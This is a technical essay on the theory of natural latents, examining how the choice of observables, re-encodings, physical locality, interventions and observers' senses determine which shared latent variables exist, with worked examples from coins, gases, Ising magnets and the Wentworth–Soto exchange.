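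The theory assumes a *factorisation* in place of given variables. A factorisation is a set of basic variables, called factors, such that choosing one value for each factor always picks out exactly one outcome. The results A and B are factors of the four outcomes. Every other variable has a *history*, the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of report 1 is A alone, and the history of the first newspaper is A and B.

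Two variables whose histories share no factor are independent whenever the factors are independent. Conversely, if two variables are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent, their histories share no factor. If the two coins are the factors, their histories don't overlap, but the note's history contains both coins and so overlaps with each coin's history. The note is independent of a coin only because the tosses are fair, and biased tosses would make them dependent.

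Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache, Lang, Eisenstat and Dell develop the idea further in *Factored space models*. They want a theory of causation that can include a detailed variable and a coarser version of it in the same model. The usual causal diagrams start from a fixed list of variables and work badly when one variable is a function of others, such as a coarser version of a detailed one.

A factored space lets us compare groupings without favouring any of them, but someone still has to supply the factorisation. The four outcomes of the two matches have four possible factorisations. One treats the whole outcome as a single factor. Each of the others uses two of these variables: the first result, the second result, and whether the results match. If both matches are even contests, any two of these variables are independent, so the probabilities give no reason to prefer one pair. If the home side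 has a 60% chance of winning the first match and a 70% chance of winning the second, only the two results are independent.

Unequal probabilities can therefore narrow the choice, though they never exclude the factorisation with a single factor. The number of candidates also grows quickly. The art project has only three coin tosses, but their eight outcomes have 1,681 factorisations.

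## Could a free choice of variables produce or erase any latent?

In a finite factored set, any way of sorting the possible outcomes counts as a variable. This allows much more than regrouping the old variables, because a new variable can mix several of them. A *joint re-encoding* describes a system by such mixed variables without losing information, so anyone who knows all the new variables can work out all the old ones.

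Changing the variables can change whether an exact natural latent exists. For example, a coin toss X1 and a copy X2 that is wrong one time in ten have no exact natural latent. We can replace X2 with E, which records whether the copy is wrong, and X1 and E together still determine X2. But an error is equally likely whichever way the coin lands, so X1 and E are independent, and their natural latent is a constant.

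We can do the same in the art project by keeping Alice's picture and replacing Bob's with just his purple stroke. The new pair still determines both pictures, because Alice's picture shows where the green stroke is. But Alice's picture and Bob's purple stroke have nothing in common, so the green stroke is no longer a natural latent.

### Making continuous variables independent

Re-encoding variables to make them independent doesn't always work when they are discrete. Suppose a pair of bits is 00, 01 or 10, each with probability 1/3. Two independent variables with at least two values each have at least four possible combinations, but this pair has only three states. The only way to make the new variables independent is to put the whole state into one and make the other constant.

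For continuous variables with a joint probability density, a method called the Darmois construction always works. With two variables, it goes as follows:

Y1 = the probability that X1 is at most the value observed

Y2 = the probability that X2 is at most the value observed, given the observed value of X1

Y1 is the percentile of X1, written as a number between 0 and 1. Y2 is the percentile of X2 among cases with the same X1. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in any group, so Y2 has the same distribution whatever X1 is. Y2 is therefore independent of X1, and so of Y1. No information is lost, because Y1 determines X1, and X1 and Y2 together determine X2.

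Suppose the heights of fathers and sons follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. One father is 2 standard deviations above average and his son is 0.4 above. The son is taller than 66% of all sons but only 16% of the sons of equally tall fathers, so Y2 is 0.16. The two heights share 0.32 bits of information, while Y1 and Y2 share none.

The construction also erases exact natural latents. Suppose Alice and Bob each write down a number. A coin toss G decides whether both numbers lie between 0 and 1 or both lie between 1 and 2, and each person then picks at random within that range. Either number reveals G, and the numbers are independent given G, so G is a natural latent with an entropy of 1 bit. Here the construction halves Alice's number and keeps only the part of Bob's number after the decimal point:

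| Alice's number | Bob's number | Y1 | Y2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Y1 still reveals G, which is 1 when Y1 is at least 0.5, but Y2 gives no information about G. If we start with Bob's number instead, only his new variable reveals G. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) that changing the order of the variables changes the solution.

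A third variable becomes a percentile among the cases with the same X1 and X2, and so on for any further variables. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) restates the general theorem, which Hyvärinen and Pajunen published in 1999, and describes it as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the standard method for making vectors perpendicular by removing from each one any part that is a combination of the earlier ones.

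Hyvärinen and Pajunen were working on *independent component analysis*, which tries to recover separate sources from mixtures of them, such as the voices at a party from several microphones. If the sources are independent and the mixtures are not, independence should identify the sources. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when this works. If each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, and the voices don't follow normal distributions, the method recovers them up to order and volume. If the mixing can be any invertible function, the method fails, because the Darmois construction produces independent variables that may have little to do with the voices. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result "absurd", because by independence alone any microphone's recording could count as one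 of the sources.

Researchers in that field have responded by adding assumptions. Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, list many of them, including structure over time, several views of the same sources, and limits on how the sources are mixed. They define sources by how they act on the observed data. In the simplest case, each source in an image controls its own set of pixels. This can identify the right sources, but only by taking the pixels as given, and the pixels are a choice of observables.

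### Making a latent out of independent bits

Re-encoding can also produce a natural latent where there was none. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits. As three observables they have only the trivial latent. Now describe the same system by two variables:

Y1 = (A, B) and Y2 = (A, C)

Both reveal A, and they are independent once A is known, so A is an exact natural latent with an entropy of 1 bit.

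Every exact natural latent, apart from a constant, needs some repetition across the variables, such as the appearance of A in both Y1 and Y2. One might object that repeating A is cheating, but a rule against overlapping variables would also exclude the standard example, because Alice's and Bob's pictures both contain the green stroke. The pictures seem more legitimate because there really are two sheets of paper with a green stroke on each, a fact that the probabilities of the eight outcomes don't include.

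They don't single out the green stroke either. Let Q record whether an odd or even number of the strokes G, P1 and P2 are on the left. Together, (Q, P1) and (Q, P2) determine all three strokes, because Q and the two purple strokes determine the green one. The natural latent of this new pair is Q, which is independent of G. The new pair has the same probability table as the two pictures, with two blocks and eight entries of 1/8, so someone who saw only the numbers in the two tables couldn't tell which belonged to the pictures.

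Any of the 35 ways to divide eight equally likely outcomes into two halves, not just Q, can be made an exact natural latent. Each half contains four outcomes, so two bits are enough to identify an outcome within its half. The division becomes an exact natural latent when each observable contains a different one of these bits, along with the bit that identifies the half.

A change of variables can also produce a latent without explicitly copying a bit. Running the Darmois construction backwards turns two independent numbers between 0 and 1 into Alice's and Bob's numbers. It doubles the first number and adds 1 to the second whenever the first was at least 0.5 before doubling. There are still only two numbers, but G is now a natural latent between them.

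### A re-encoding that physicists use

The centre of mass is harder to reject than Q, which most people would dismiss as a strange thing to measure. When no outside force acts on a body, its centre of mass moves in a straight line at a constant speed, however its particles interact. Physicists therefore often describe a body by its centre of mass and its particles' displacements from that centre, and a critic of natural latents has based an objection on this description.

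Take 2,000 particles of equal mass along a line, with positions

Xi = M + Zi

where M is the position of the body and Zi is the scatter of particle i around it. Suppose M has a standard deviation of 10 cm, each Zi has one of 1 cm, and all of them are normal and independent.

M is a good approximate natural latent over two halves of 1,000 particles each. The particles are independent given M, so M is an exact mediator. The average position of either half gives M to within about 0.03 cm. The halves share 7.80 bits of information. Together they provide 8.80 bits about M, and the second half adds only 0.50 bits to what the first gives, much as with two batches of coin flips.

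Let C be the average of all 2,000 positions, and let Di = Xi − C be the displacement of each position from that average. Moving the whole body moves Xi and C by the same amount, so M cancels out of every displacement. C therefore contains all 8.80 bits about M, and the displacements contain none. With normal scatter, C is also independent of all the displacements together, so if C is one observable and the displacements are the other, the natural latent is a constant.

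Putting C in a block with the first 1,000 displacements, and the other 1,000 in a second block, produces a new latent but doesn't bring M back. The displacements of all 2,000 particles add up to zero, so the sum over the first half is always minus the sum over the second. Either block therefore determines this sum, and with normal scatter the blocks are independent given its value, so the sum is an exact natural latent. It measures only how unevenly the scatter happens to fall between the halves, and the average displacement of a half is typically about 0.02 cm. This choice of variables has replaced a latent about where the body is with one about an accident of its scatter, and the new latent satisfies the formal conditions better because it is exact.

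A slightly different choice removes that latent as well. It keeps C but measures each particle from the average of the particles before it on the list, giving X2 − X1, then X3 − (X1 + X2)/2, and so on. Physicists call these Jacobi coordinates and use them for small systems of interacting bodies. If the scatter is normal, the 1,999 differences and C are all independent of one another, so every grouping of them has only the trivial latent.

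The independence in this calculation is exact only if the scatter is normal. But M cancels out of the displacements whatever the scatter's distribution, so nobody could recover M from the displacements alone.

### Three boxes of donuts

The re-encodings so far mix information from different parts of a system. A milder freedom is to choose what to look at within each part. Rimon raises a puzzle about this in the comments on *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell. Imagine taking one donut from each of three boxes. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small donuts. Boxes 1 and 2 also have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate, but box 3 has a different one. The puzzle is whether the extra resemblance between boxes 1 and 2 means that there is no natural latent, even though all three boxes share a size ratio.

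In an exact version, each observable is a batch large enough to reveal both of its box's ratios. Let S be the size ratio, F the flavour ratio of the first two boxes and G the flavour ratio of the third. Each is one of two possible values, settled by a separate fair coin toss. Then

X1 = X2 = (S, F) and X3 = (S, G)

A redundant latent must be a function of both (S, F) and (S, G), so it can contain no information beyond S. But boxes 1 and 2 also share F, which S doesn't explain, so S has a mediation error of 1 bit and the three observables have no natural latent.

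If we look only at the sizes, all three are S, so S is an exact natural latent. The three flavours, F, F and G, have no natural latent, because only a constant is redundant and a constant doesn't explain why the first two match. A reply to Rimon proposes looking only at sizes and treating flavour as part of the rest of the world. It compares this with how people group objects by shape, material or origin and get a different concept each time. Condensation would keep both facts by attaching S to all three boxes and F to the first two.

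Rimon found it plausible that the donut data were simply badly divided, and sketched a search that would try every division and rank the resulting latents by some measure of usefulness. But that measure would then determine which concepts the search produced.

The reply raises a different problem. If we may pick out any aspect of each object, we can probably find a latent for any collection. A good method should return the concept of a tree when given 1,000 trees, and nothing when given 200 each of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and papers in continental philosophy. But everything is slightly correlated with everything else, so a search through all possible aspects would probably return a latent for the mixed collection too.

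I think this worry is too strong in the exact case, because choosing an aspect of each object separately can't create shared information. If a latent is natural over the chosen aspects, each aspect determines it, and so does each whole object. The latent can therefore contain only information that each tyre, atom and paper contains on its own. A slight correlation isn't enough, as the noisy copy of a coin toss showed. If the objects are independent, they have only a constant in common, whatever aspects we choose.

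The worry does apply to accidental details. If each object comes with a record of the day it was collected, and all the objects were collected on the same unknown day, that day is an exact natural latent over the recorded dates. The worry also applies to approximate latents if the permitted error is large compared with the information the objects share, because almost any variable then qualifies as a latent.

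### Would it help to measure how much of each object the latent covers?

The same reply suggests rejecting the latent if the chosen aspect accounts for too small a share of the whole object's entropy. For the donuts, size accounts for 1 of the 2 bits in each observable, or 50%.

But the share depends on how much else we record. Suppose we also record 8 bits of irrelevant detail about each box, such as the pattern of scratches on its lid, and these details are unrelated between boxes. Size now accounts for only 1 of the 10 bits recorded per box, though the sizes haven't changed. If we record only size, the share rises to 100%. The test was meant to constrain the choice of variables, but its result depends on that choice.

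It would also reject the temperature of a gas, the standard example of a natural latent. The exact state of a litre of air has an entropy of roughly 8 × 10^23 bits. Specifying the temperature to a millionth of a degree over a 100-degree range takes about 27 bits, which is about 3 × 10^−23 of that entropy. A threshold low enough to admit temperature would admit nearly anything else.

A better comparison is with the information that the objects share. The three donut observables have a total correlation of 3 bits, and S explains 2 of them. Scratches don't affect this figure because the boxes don't share them. The comparison also works fairly well for the mixed collection. Suppose each of the 1,000 objects shows 1 bit common to them all and 10 bits common to its own kind. The common bit explains 999 of the 10,949 bits of total correlation, or 9%, because most of what the objects share is shared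 only within a kind. With 1,000 trees, all 11 bits are common to the whole collection and explain all of the total correlation.

The comparison must use the whole objects, because any latent that is natural over the chosen aspects explains 100% of what those aspects share. Neither measure can detect a joint re-encoding, because the odd-or-even bit Q makes up half of each of its observables and explains everything they share, just as the green stroke does for the two pictures.

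### Any function of the state

With no limits on the variables, one construction can produce or erase any latent. Let W be the complete state of a system and let L be any function of W. Take two observables:

Y1 = W and Y2 = L

Let L be any function of the whole state W, and suppose the observables are Y1 = W and Y2 = L. Both observables determine L, so L satisfies redundancy. L also determines Y2, so the observables are independent given L. L is therefore an exact natural latent, and the observables preserve all the information in the state because Y1 = W. A constant L leaves only the trivial latent, and L = W makes the entire state the latent.

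There are 4,140 ways to sort the eight outcomes of the art project into classes, and each is the exact natural latent of some pair of observables. The probability distribution over a system's states therefore doesn't determine its natural latents. Two people who agree on the probability of every state but choose different observables can have latents that are exact, unique for their own observables and independent of each other.

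Some choices of variables are still less reasonable than others. Y2 = L is absurd, because it adds nothing to Y1 and someone picked it to give the desired answer. But rejecting it requires a reason other than the probabilities.

Even a simple limit on the choice of variables can exclude most of the possible latents. The two football matches have four possible combinations of results, which can be sorted into classes in 15 ways, so a free choice of variables allows 15 different latents. If the only observables allowed are the four newspaper reports and blocks made from them, with no report in more than one block, just four latents remain: a constant, A, B, and the pair of both results. This limit excludes "whether the two results match". Requiring the observables to be separate in space or time, as Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them, would be a similar limit.

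## Does the physical world favour one way of dividing it up?

If the probabilities can't determine which observables to use, perhaps physics can. Wentworth and three of his critics argued about this in 2023. In *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his earlier work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) objected that all his definitions depended on how someone divides a system into variables. They would have accepted this if every reasonable division gave the same result, but they gave an example in which two reasonable divisions give different results.

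In one example, two particles on a line are always either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each particle's position reveals the sign, but if the variables are instead the centre of mass and the separation between the particles, only the centre of mass reveals it. Physicists use both descriptions, and the critics saw no way to tell which was right. They accepted that one choice might be intuitively right in most practical cases, but called this "extremely speculative" and said nobody had a good theory for finding that choice.

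The exchange took place two years before the 2025 definition used here. Chan, Lang and Jenner were discussing three older definitions, based on resampling, minimal latents and information at a distance. Their objection still applies because the 2025 definition also takes the observables as given.

Suppose a coin toss decides the sign, and each particle then lands at random within a metre of the origin on that side. The sign is an exact natural latent over the two positions, with an entropy of 1 bit. The separation reveals nothing about the sign, so over the centre and the separation only a constant is redundant. The constant isn't a mediator either, because particles nearly a metre apart must have their centre about half a metre from the origin. The centre and the separation share 0.44 bits in this way, so the new variables have no exact natural latent at all. (Figures in this section that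 no source is credited with are this text's own calculations.)

### Wentworth's answer and the reply

Wentworth answered in the comments that the local and causal structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up. He thought this was enough for different minds to converge on the same abstractions. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches of spacetime that are far apart. People can still describe the inside of each patch in different ways, but he said that this freedom doesn't affect natural abstractions.

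That last claim is correct for the present definition, because rewriting one observable without loss leaves every entropy in the two conditions unchanged.

The resampling definition needed an amendment because it can count local details as redundant. It repeatedly picks one variable and redraws it at random, given the current values of all the others. Whatever survives many rounds counts as redundant. Suppose two neighbouring variables are copies of each other and unrelated to anything else. Redrawing either one gives the same value again, because the other still holds it, so their shared value survives. Wentworth therefore proposed redrawing small sets of variables together, which erases such details.

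One of the three critics raised several doubts, the first being that even a change involving only a few variables can matter if the number redrawn together is fixed. The critic gave no example, but four newspapers that all report the same match result, A, provide one. If we redraw any three reports at a time, the fourth restores A. If we replace the second report with a note of whether it agrees with the first, the note always reads "agrees", so only three variables still contain A, and redrawing those three together erases it. The change involved two variables, fewer than the three being redrawn, and it removed all the redundant information. Under the present definition, it also destroys the natural latent, unless the second report shares a block with at least one of the others.

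The critic's second doubt, that many local changes can add up to a global one if their neighbourhoods overlap, is correct. Suppose 1,000 coins lie in a row. Moving from left to right, we replace each result after the first with the XOR of itself and the new value on its left. Each step involves only two neighbours, but the last value ends up depending on all 1,000 coins.

A less drastic series of steps can remove a natural latent while keeping every variable local. Suppose 1,000 patches of a room lie in a row, and each contains a detail of its own and an indication of whether the room is warm or cold. Whether the room is warm or cold is the natural latent between the left 500 patches and the right 500. We replace "warm" or "cold" in each patch with whether it matches the patch on its left, starting from the right-hand end. The first 499 steps involve only the right-hand block, and its leftmost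 patch still shows whether the room is warm or cold. The next step compares that patch with its neighbour across the boundary. Every patch in the right-hand block now contains only its own detail and "matches", so the block no longer carries information about the temperature and the natural latent is trivial.

Each new variable compares two adjacent patches, so a ban on variables that combine distant places doesn't exclude it. Such variables aren't contrived either, since a thermocouple, a common type of thermometer, responds to the temperature difference between its two ends.

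A stricter rule would require each observable to be the complete state of one region of space. A list of comparisons breaks this rule because it leaves out whether the right-hand region is warm or cold. The rule also excludes the centre of mass and the odd-or-even bit Q. This rule may be what Wentworth meant by patches, and it leaves only the choice of regions open.

### Is the centre of mass a fair counterexample?

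The critic's main example was a large number of particles described by their centre of mass and their displacements from it. The critic found this description perfectly reasonable and suspected that Wentworth's idea of "reasonable" excluded some descriptions physicists might want to use. As the earlier calculation showed, switching to these coordinates can replace a latent about where a body is with one about a chance feature of how its particles are scattered.

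One can answer that coordinates and observables serve different purposes. A physicist may solve a problem in whatever coordinates make it easy and still treat the left and right halves of the body as the things being observed. Physicists do choose coordinates for convenience. *On a Center-of-Mass System of Coordinates for Symmetric Classical and Quantum Many-Body* (2019) constructs a new set for systems of identical bodies that includes the centre of mass and, unlike the usual Jacobi coordinates, preserves the symmetry between the bodies. Using the new set does not change the bodies themselves.

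But the example also shows that local structure and causal structure, which Wentworth put together, can favour different divisions. The centre of mass of an undisturbed body moves in the same way whatever happens inside it, while the motion of each particle depends on many others. The centre of mass is therefore a better part than any particle if parts should affect each other as little as possible, but the particles are better if parts should occupy separate regions. Anyone who appeals to "local/causal structure" has to say which takes priority, because the natural latent depends on the answer.

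Wentworth's next reply conceded that finite systems had proved harder than he expected, but it didn't return to the choice of variables.

### What locality leaves open

Even if we accept only complete states of regions, we still have to choose the regions. In a later discussion of the donut puzzle, a commenter who also relied on spacetime locality accepted that the pieces could be larger or smaller, and coarser in some directions or places than in others. They still expected locality to settle most of what matters.

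In the art project, the physical world doesn't favour one division. Suppose Alice and Bob hang their pictures on a wall, one above the other. A horizontal cut separates the two sheets, so the natural latent is the position of the green stroke. A vertical cut separates the left halves of both sheets from the right halves, which, as we saw at the start, makes the latent the position of every stroke. Locality rules out dividing the strokes by colour, since the two colours are mixed together on both sheets, but it allows both cuts because each divides the wall into two connected regions.

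### Chunks of gas and grids of magnets

A better argument for locality is that in many physical systems the exact choice of regions hardly matters. Wentworth and Lorell describe a gas at equilibrium as a set of chunks, each far larger than a molecule and not too close to the others. Moving the chunks, reshaping them or doubling their size would not change the natural latent, which is the temperature.

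The chunks have to be large because a single molecule's speed is very weak evidence about the temperature. Warm and cold air both contain many fast and many slow molecules. A cube of air a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 25 million molecules, and their speeds determine the temperature to within about 0.05 degrees. The speeds of the molecules in a cubic millimetre determine it to within about two millionths of a degree.

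The chunks also need some distance between them. In a real gas, molecules on one side of a boundary attract or repel those just across it, so chunks that touch have slightly more in common than their temperature. Wentworth made this requirement explicit in an earlier talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. He takes as an input which variables are "nearby" each variable, and his formula for the whole system applies only to variables that are all far apart.

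The Ising model, a standard toy model of magnets, makes the effect of distance easier to measure. It consists of tiny magnets on a large square grid, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. If this tendency is weak, distant parts of the grid are independent and the natural latent between them is a constant. If it is strong, most of the magnets end up pointing the same way, and this majority direction is the natural latent between distant parts. On a very large grid, the behaviour changes at the strength where two magnets on their own would match about 71% of the time.

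Suppose two magnets on their own would match 73% of the time, just above that threshold. According to the model's exact solution, about 96% of the magnets then point in the consensus direction. Observing a single magnet leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the consensus, while observing nine magnets spread far apart leaves about 0.0001 bits.

But the consensus is a very poor mediator between single magnets, because the exceptions come in clumps. Only 4% of magnets point against the consensus, but each neighbour of such a magnet has a 28% chance of doing the same. Each pair of neighbours therefore shares about 0.02 bits that the consensus doesn't explain. A grid of a million magnets can be divided into 500,000 such pairs, so by the rule for merging, the consensus has a mediation error of at least 11,000 bits when every magnet is its own observable. Two large squares in distant parts of the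 grid share almost no information beyond the consensus, because each clump lies within one square or the other.

Only a small minority of possible groupings are good. If each magnet were assigned to one of two blocks by coin toss, about half of all neighbouring pairs would be split between the blocks, and the consensus would again be a poor mediator. Random mixing therefore harms the magnets' latent, although it stabilised the one for the terriers and greyhounds, which sorting removed. Keeping neighbouring magnets together prevents this harm. The consensus is robust only across groupings into compact, well-separated chunks, and we need a notion of distance to identify those chunks.

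### When do different chunks give different latents?

The chunks can also be too far apart. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before it could matter in another galaxy. They suspect that most interesting abstractions exist only at moderate distances. They also ask whether the levels of abstraction are clearly separate or merge gradually.

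In some systems no distance works. Suppose the magnets form a single row instead of a grid, and each matches the next 90% of the time. Because influence passes only along the row, two chunks share exactly as much information as the two magnets at their nearest ends, however long the chunks are.

| Distance between the nearest ends | Information the chunks share |
| --- | --- |
| 1 magnet | 0.53 bits |
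| 2 magnets | 0.32 bits |
| 5 magnets | 0.08 bits |
| 10 magnets | 0.008 bits |
| 20 magnets | 0.0001 bits |

At every distance one end is a noisy copy of the other, so there is never an exact natural latent. The constant becomes a better approximation as the chunks move apart, but only because there is less correlation to explain. In the grid, the consensus doesn't fade with distance. Near the threshold, though, a natural latent is hard to find even in the grid, because clumps of magnets grow to all sizes and no fixed chunk size can contain them.

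A room also has a single temperature only when its air is in equilibrium. If a radiator heats one end and a cold window cools the other, each small region has its own approximate temperature, and a chunk of air by the window doesn't reveal the temperature by the radiator.

Chunks can meet all three requirements and still give different latents. Suppose a sliding wall that blocks heat separates two gases. The wall moves until the pressures are equal, but the temperatures stay different. Two chunks from the left-hand gas share its pressure and temperature, while chunks from opposite sides share only the pressure. All the chunks are large and well separated, and each gas is at equilibrium. Neither latent is wrong, and condensation could keep both by attaching the pressure to both gases and each temperature to its own gas. But someone who uses a single natural latent has to decide whether to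 treat the system as one gas or two.

Physics therefore provides much of what Wentworth wanted. Within a uniform body of gas, or a grid of magnets well above the threshold, two people who choose their chunks independently will almost certainly find the same latent, provided they roughly agree about size and distance and are looking at the same body. But the requirements for good chunks don't determine where a body ends.

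### A parallel in quantum physics

Quantum physicists face a similar problem when they divide a wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum system, into *branches* that each correspond to a definite large-scale outcome. Riedel (2016) notes in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction* that most intuitions about branches come from toy models with arbitrarily chosen preferred variables. He starts instead from a given division of space into regions and looks for facts recorded redundantly in many separate regions. If the records aren't too fragile or too spread out, the division into branches at a given moment is unique. Rewriting the contents of any one region doesn't change the division, but mixing regions does, which matches Wentworth's claim about patches. The uniqueness has a similar limitation, because the obvious definitions of "fragile"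 require choosing a length scale. The title of Riedel's later paper, *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* (2025), indicates that the problem remains open. Space itself may not be a secure starting point either. Donnelly and Giddings (2016) argue that even the definition of locality comes into question once a quantum theory includes gravity.

### Does "dog" survive a change of features?

Locality does not directly help with concepts such as "dog", because dogs are scattered all over the world. Wentworth and Lorell treat a concept like this as a cluster in a space with an axis for every property an animal could have, such as its genome, its fur or the sound it makes. Each animal is a point in this space, and the dogs form a dense group. When a researcher asked them how to choose the axes, they answered that the choice makes little difference, because clustering by genome and clustering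 by appearance both separate dogs from other animals. They look specifically for clusters that survive such changes of axes.

This is the same kind of robustness as in the gas, with features in place of chunks. "Dog" is approximately a natural latent over the features of an animal if many different sets of features reveal it and the features are otherwise nearly independent.

A commenter objected that this only moves the problem from choosing objects to choosing properties. The commenter argued that there are nearly infinitely many possible axes, and that people consider genomes, fur and barking because they already know what dogs are like. The commenter wanted an account that starts from basic facts about the world and arrives at dogs, much as thermodynamics started by observing that heat can move things and only later arrived at entropy. Wentworth expected robustness to the choice of axes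 to be the essential part of the answer.

The objection is only partly right. Someone who already has the concept "dog" can choose features that reveal it, but can't make unrelated features agree. A dog's genome and appearance agree regardless of who chose to measure them. Measuring fur, barking and genomes wouldn't reveal a cluster of dogs born on a Tuesday, because the only feature that distinguishes those dogs is their day of birth.

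Recording the same fact several times can fake such agreement. A list with the date of birth, the weekday of birth and the number of days from birth to the next Sunday would make "born on a Tuesday" look robust. To reject this list, we have to judge that its entries are really one feature, which we can't learn by counting them.

The larger difficulty is that different sets of measurements can make different clusters robust. Suppose a camera trap photographs dogs and cats, and someone lists 1,000 possible measurements of each photograph. Ten of them reveal the species, 500 reveal whether it was day or night, and the rest reveal neither. About 82% of random selections of 20 measurements contain nothing about the species, while nearly all contain several that reveal the time of day. Most people who picked measurements at random would therefore find clusters for day and night, while someone who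 used only the ten species measurements would find clusters for dogs and cats. Each pair of clusters survives many changes of measurement within its own group. Wentworth and Lorell assume a "typical wide variety" of axes, but which axes are typical depends on the list they are drawn from.

### Can interventions settle the choice?

An observer who can also change things has more evidence than one who only watches, and philosophers of causation have asked whether this evidence is enough to choose the variables. In a causal model, an *intervention* sets a variable from outside and changes other variables only through that variable. But the model can describe an intervention's effects only after someone has decided which variables to include.

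In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016), the philosopher James Woodward proposes criteria for that decision. One is that intervening on a variable should have a clear effect. Total cholesterol does badly by this standard. Raising either of two kinds of cholesterol raises the total, but the two kinds affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind increased. Temperature usually does well, since a gas warmed by a flame and one warmed by friction behave alike once they have settled. Another is that one should be able to set each variable to any of its values, whatever the values of the others.

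This second criterion separates cases that the probabilities alone could not. The earlier pair (Q, P1) and (Q, P2) had the same probability table as Alice's and Bob's pictures. But Q is the same fact in both members of that pair, so nobody can set it to "odd" in one and "even" in the other. The two green strokes are separate marks on separate sheets, so anyone can redraw Alice's without changing Bob's. The criterion also rules out the construction that made an arbitrary function L of the whole state W into a natural latent, because nobody can set L without also changing W.

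A more careful re-encoding passes the test. Q1 records whether an odd or even number of strokes are on the left among Alice's green stroke and the two purple ones. Q2 does the same with Bob's green stroke in place of Alice's. The new observables are (Q1, P1) and (Q2, P2). Together they determine all four strokes, and every combination of their values is possible. As long as nobody interferes, the green strokes match, so Q1 equals Q2 and the natural latent is again the odd-or-even bit.

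A single intervention under either description can count as two under the other. Moving Alice's purple stroke changes only one sheet, but it changes both of the new observables, because that stroke contributes to Q1 and Q2. Changing P1 while keeping Q1, Q2 and P2 fixed changes only one of the new observables, but it requires moving three strokes on two sheets.

Frederick Eberhardt examines this kind of problem in *Green and Grue Causal Variables* (2016). The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. The date in the definition makes "grue" seem artificial, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Eberhardt builds on a result by Peter Spirtes that two sets of variables, each computed from the other,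 can describe the same causal system. He asks whether interventions, or a preference for simpler models, could decide between them.

In the art project, interventions decide between the two descriptions if we know what an experimenter can do in one action. Someone who can touch only one sheet at a time can change Alice's picture alone, but can't change P1 alone in the new description. This favours the division into sheets, and it holds because hands, like other physical causes, act locally. Interventions therefore give locality some support that the probabilities couldn't, but only by assuming that actions are local too.

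Interventions still don't determine whether to cut the wall horizontally or vertically. Observation suggests that the left half determines the right, but someone with an eraser can remove a stroke from the left half without drawing anything on the right. Both cuts produce two regions that a person can change separately, but the natural latents still differ between the two cuts.

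## Do observers with different senses and goals find the same latents?

The wall of pictures has a different natural latent for each way of cutting it, yet most visitors would describe the pictures in much the same way. Someone who calls natural latents objective could be making any of three claims:

- Uniqueness: for given observables with given probabilities, there is only one natural latent.
- Stability: every reasonable choice of observables leads to the same natural latent.
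- Convergence: observers with different senses and goals do end up using the same latents.

Uniqueness is a theorem, while stability holds for chunks of gas but not for the two ways of dividing the wall. Convergence is a claim about actual observers, so only evidence about them can settle it. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth expects a wide range of minds to arrive at approximately the same abstract concepts.

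Observers could find the same latents without stability if they all happened to divide the world the same way. Even with stability, they could find different latents because they ignore most of what they could notice. One commenter gives the example of the whitebark pine, which grows as a sprawling shrub on high, exposed ground and as an ordinary tree lower down. People who look only at shape would put the two forms in different groups, while people who compare more features need the concept of the species.

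Observers can also share a latent without knowing its value. Wentworth's example is the typical genome of a tree species. People could tell that something made the trees of one species alike long before anyone could read DNA.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect different observers to find the same latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system with little room for information should tend to keep it when predicting one part of the world from another. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. They present these as suggestions, and their theorems don't cover how real systems learn.

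### Pressure and the position of one particle

Martín Soto questioned stability in a conversation with Wentworth, which Soto published in 2024. The microscopic states of a gas can be grouped by pressure. Someone who cares where one particular particle is would group them differently, and knowing the pressure wouldn't help them find the particle. Soto concluded that pressure is a good summary only for some purposes.

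Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume summarise everything about a gas that is relevant to its later state. That state includes the particle's position, so the summary covers it. An observer who wants only the tenth binary digit of the position can't do better than guessing, and so needs no summary.

Soto answered that pressure was still no use to the person looking for the particle. Wentworth then argued that observers' observations, not their choices, determine what they can distinguish. In a gas, tiny measurement errors grow so fast that fine detail soon becomes useless for prediction. An observer with ordinary instruments is left with pressure, temperature and volume, and can only discard more information from there. Soto inferred, and Wentworth agreed, that an observer with other sensors would distinguish other states and might have other summaries.

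This concession matters less than it seems to if the observers agree on the parts. Suppose X1 and X2 have an exact natural latent Λ, and an observer with less precise senses sees only g1(X1) and g2(X2). Any natural latent over g1(X1) and g2(X2) can be computed from either one alone, and therefore from either X1 or X2 alone. This makes it redundant over X1 and X2, so Λ determines it. The observer may recover only part of Λ, or find no natural latent.

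For example, two halves of a metal bar might have the same paint and temperature. Someone with a camera finds the colour, someone with a thermometer finds the temperature, and neither can work out the other's latent. But anyone with both instruments would find the pair of colour and temperature, which includes both latents.

Wentworth hopes to find human concepts inside AI systems. Soto also asked what would happen if such a system came to care about some pattern of molecules. Wentworth compared the system's situation to a game in which players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, it helps to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. Such an agent learns many abstractions and can learn others when it needs them.

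Soto restated this as a process. An agent starts with the distinctions its senses provide, then builds instruments, such as thermal cameras, that let it make more. Differences between agents' original senses gradually matter less. Wentworth accepted this version, though Soto still wanted quantitative arguments for it.

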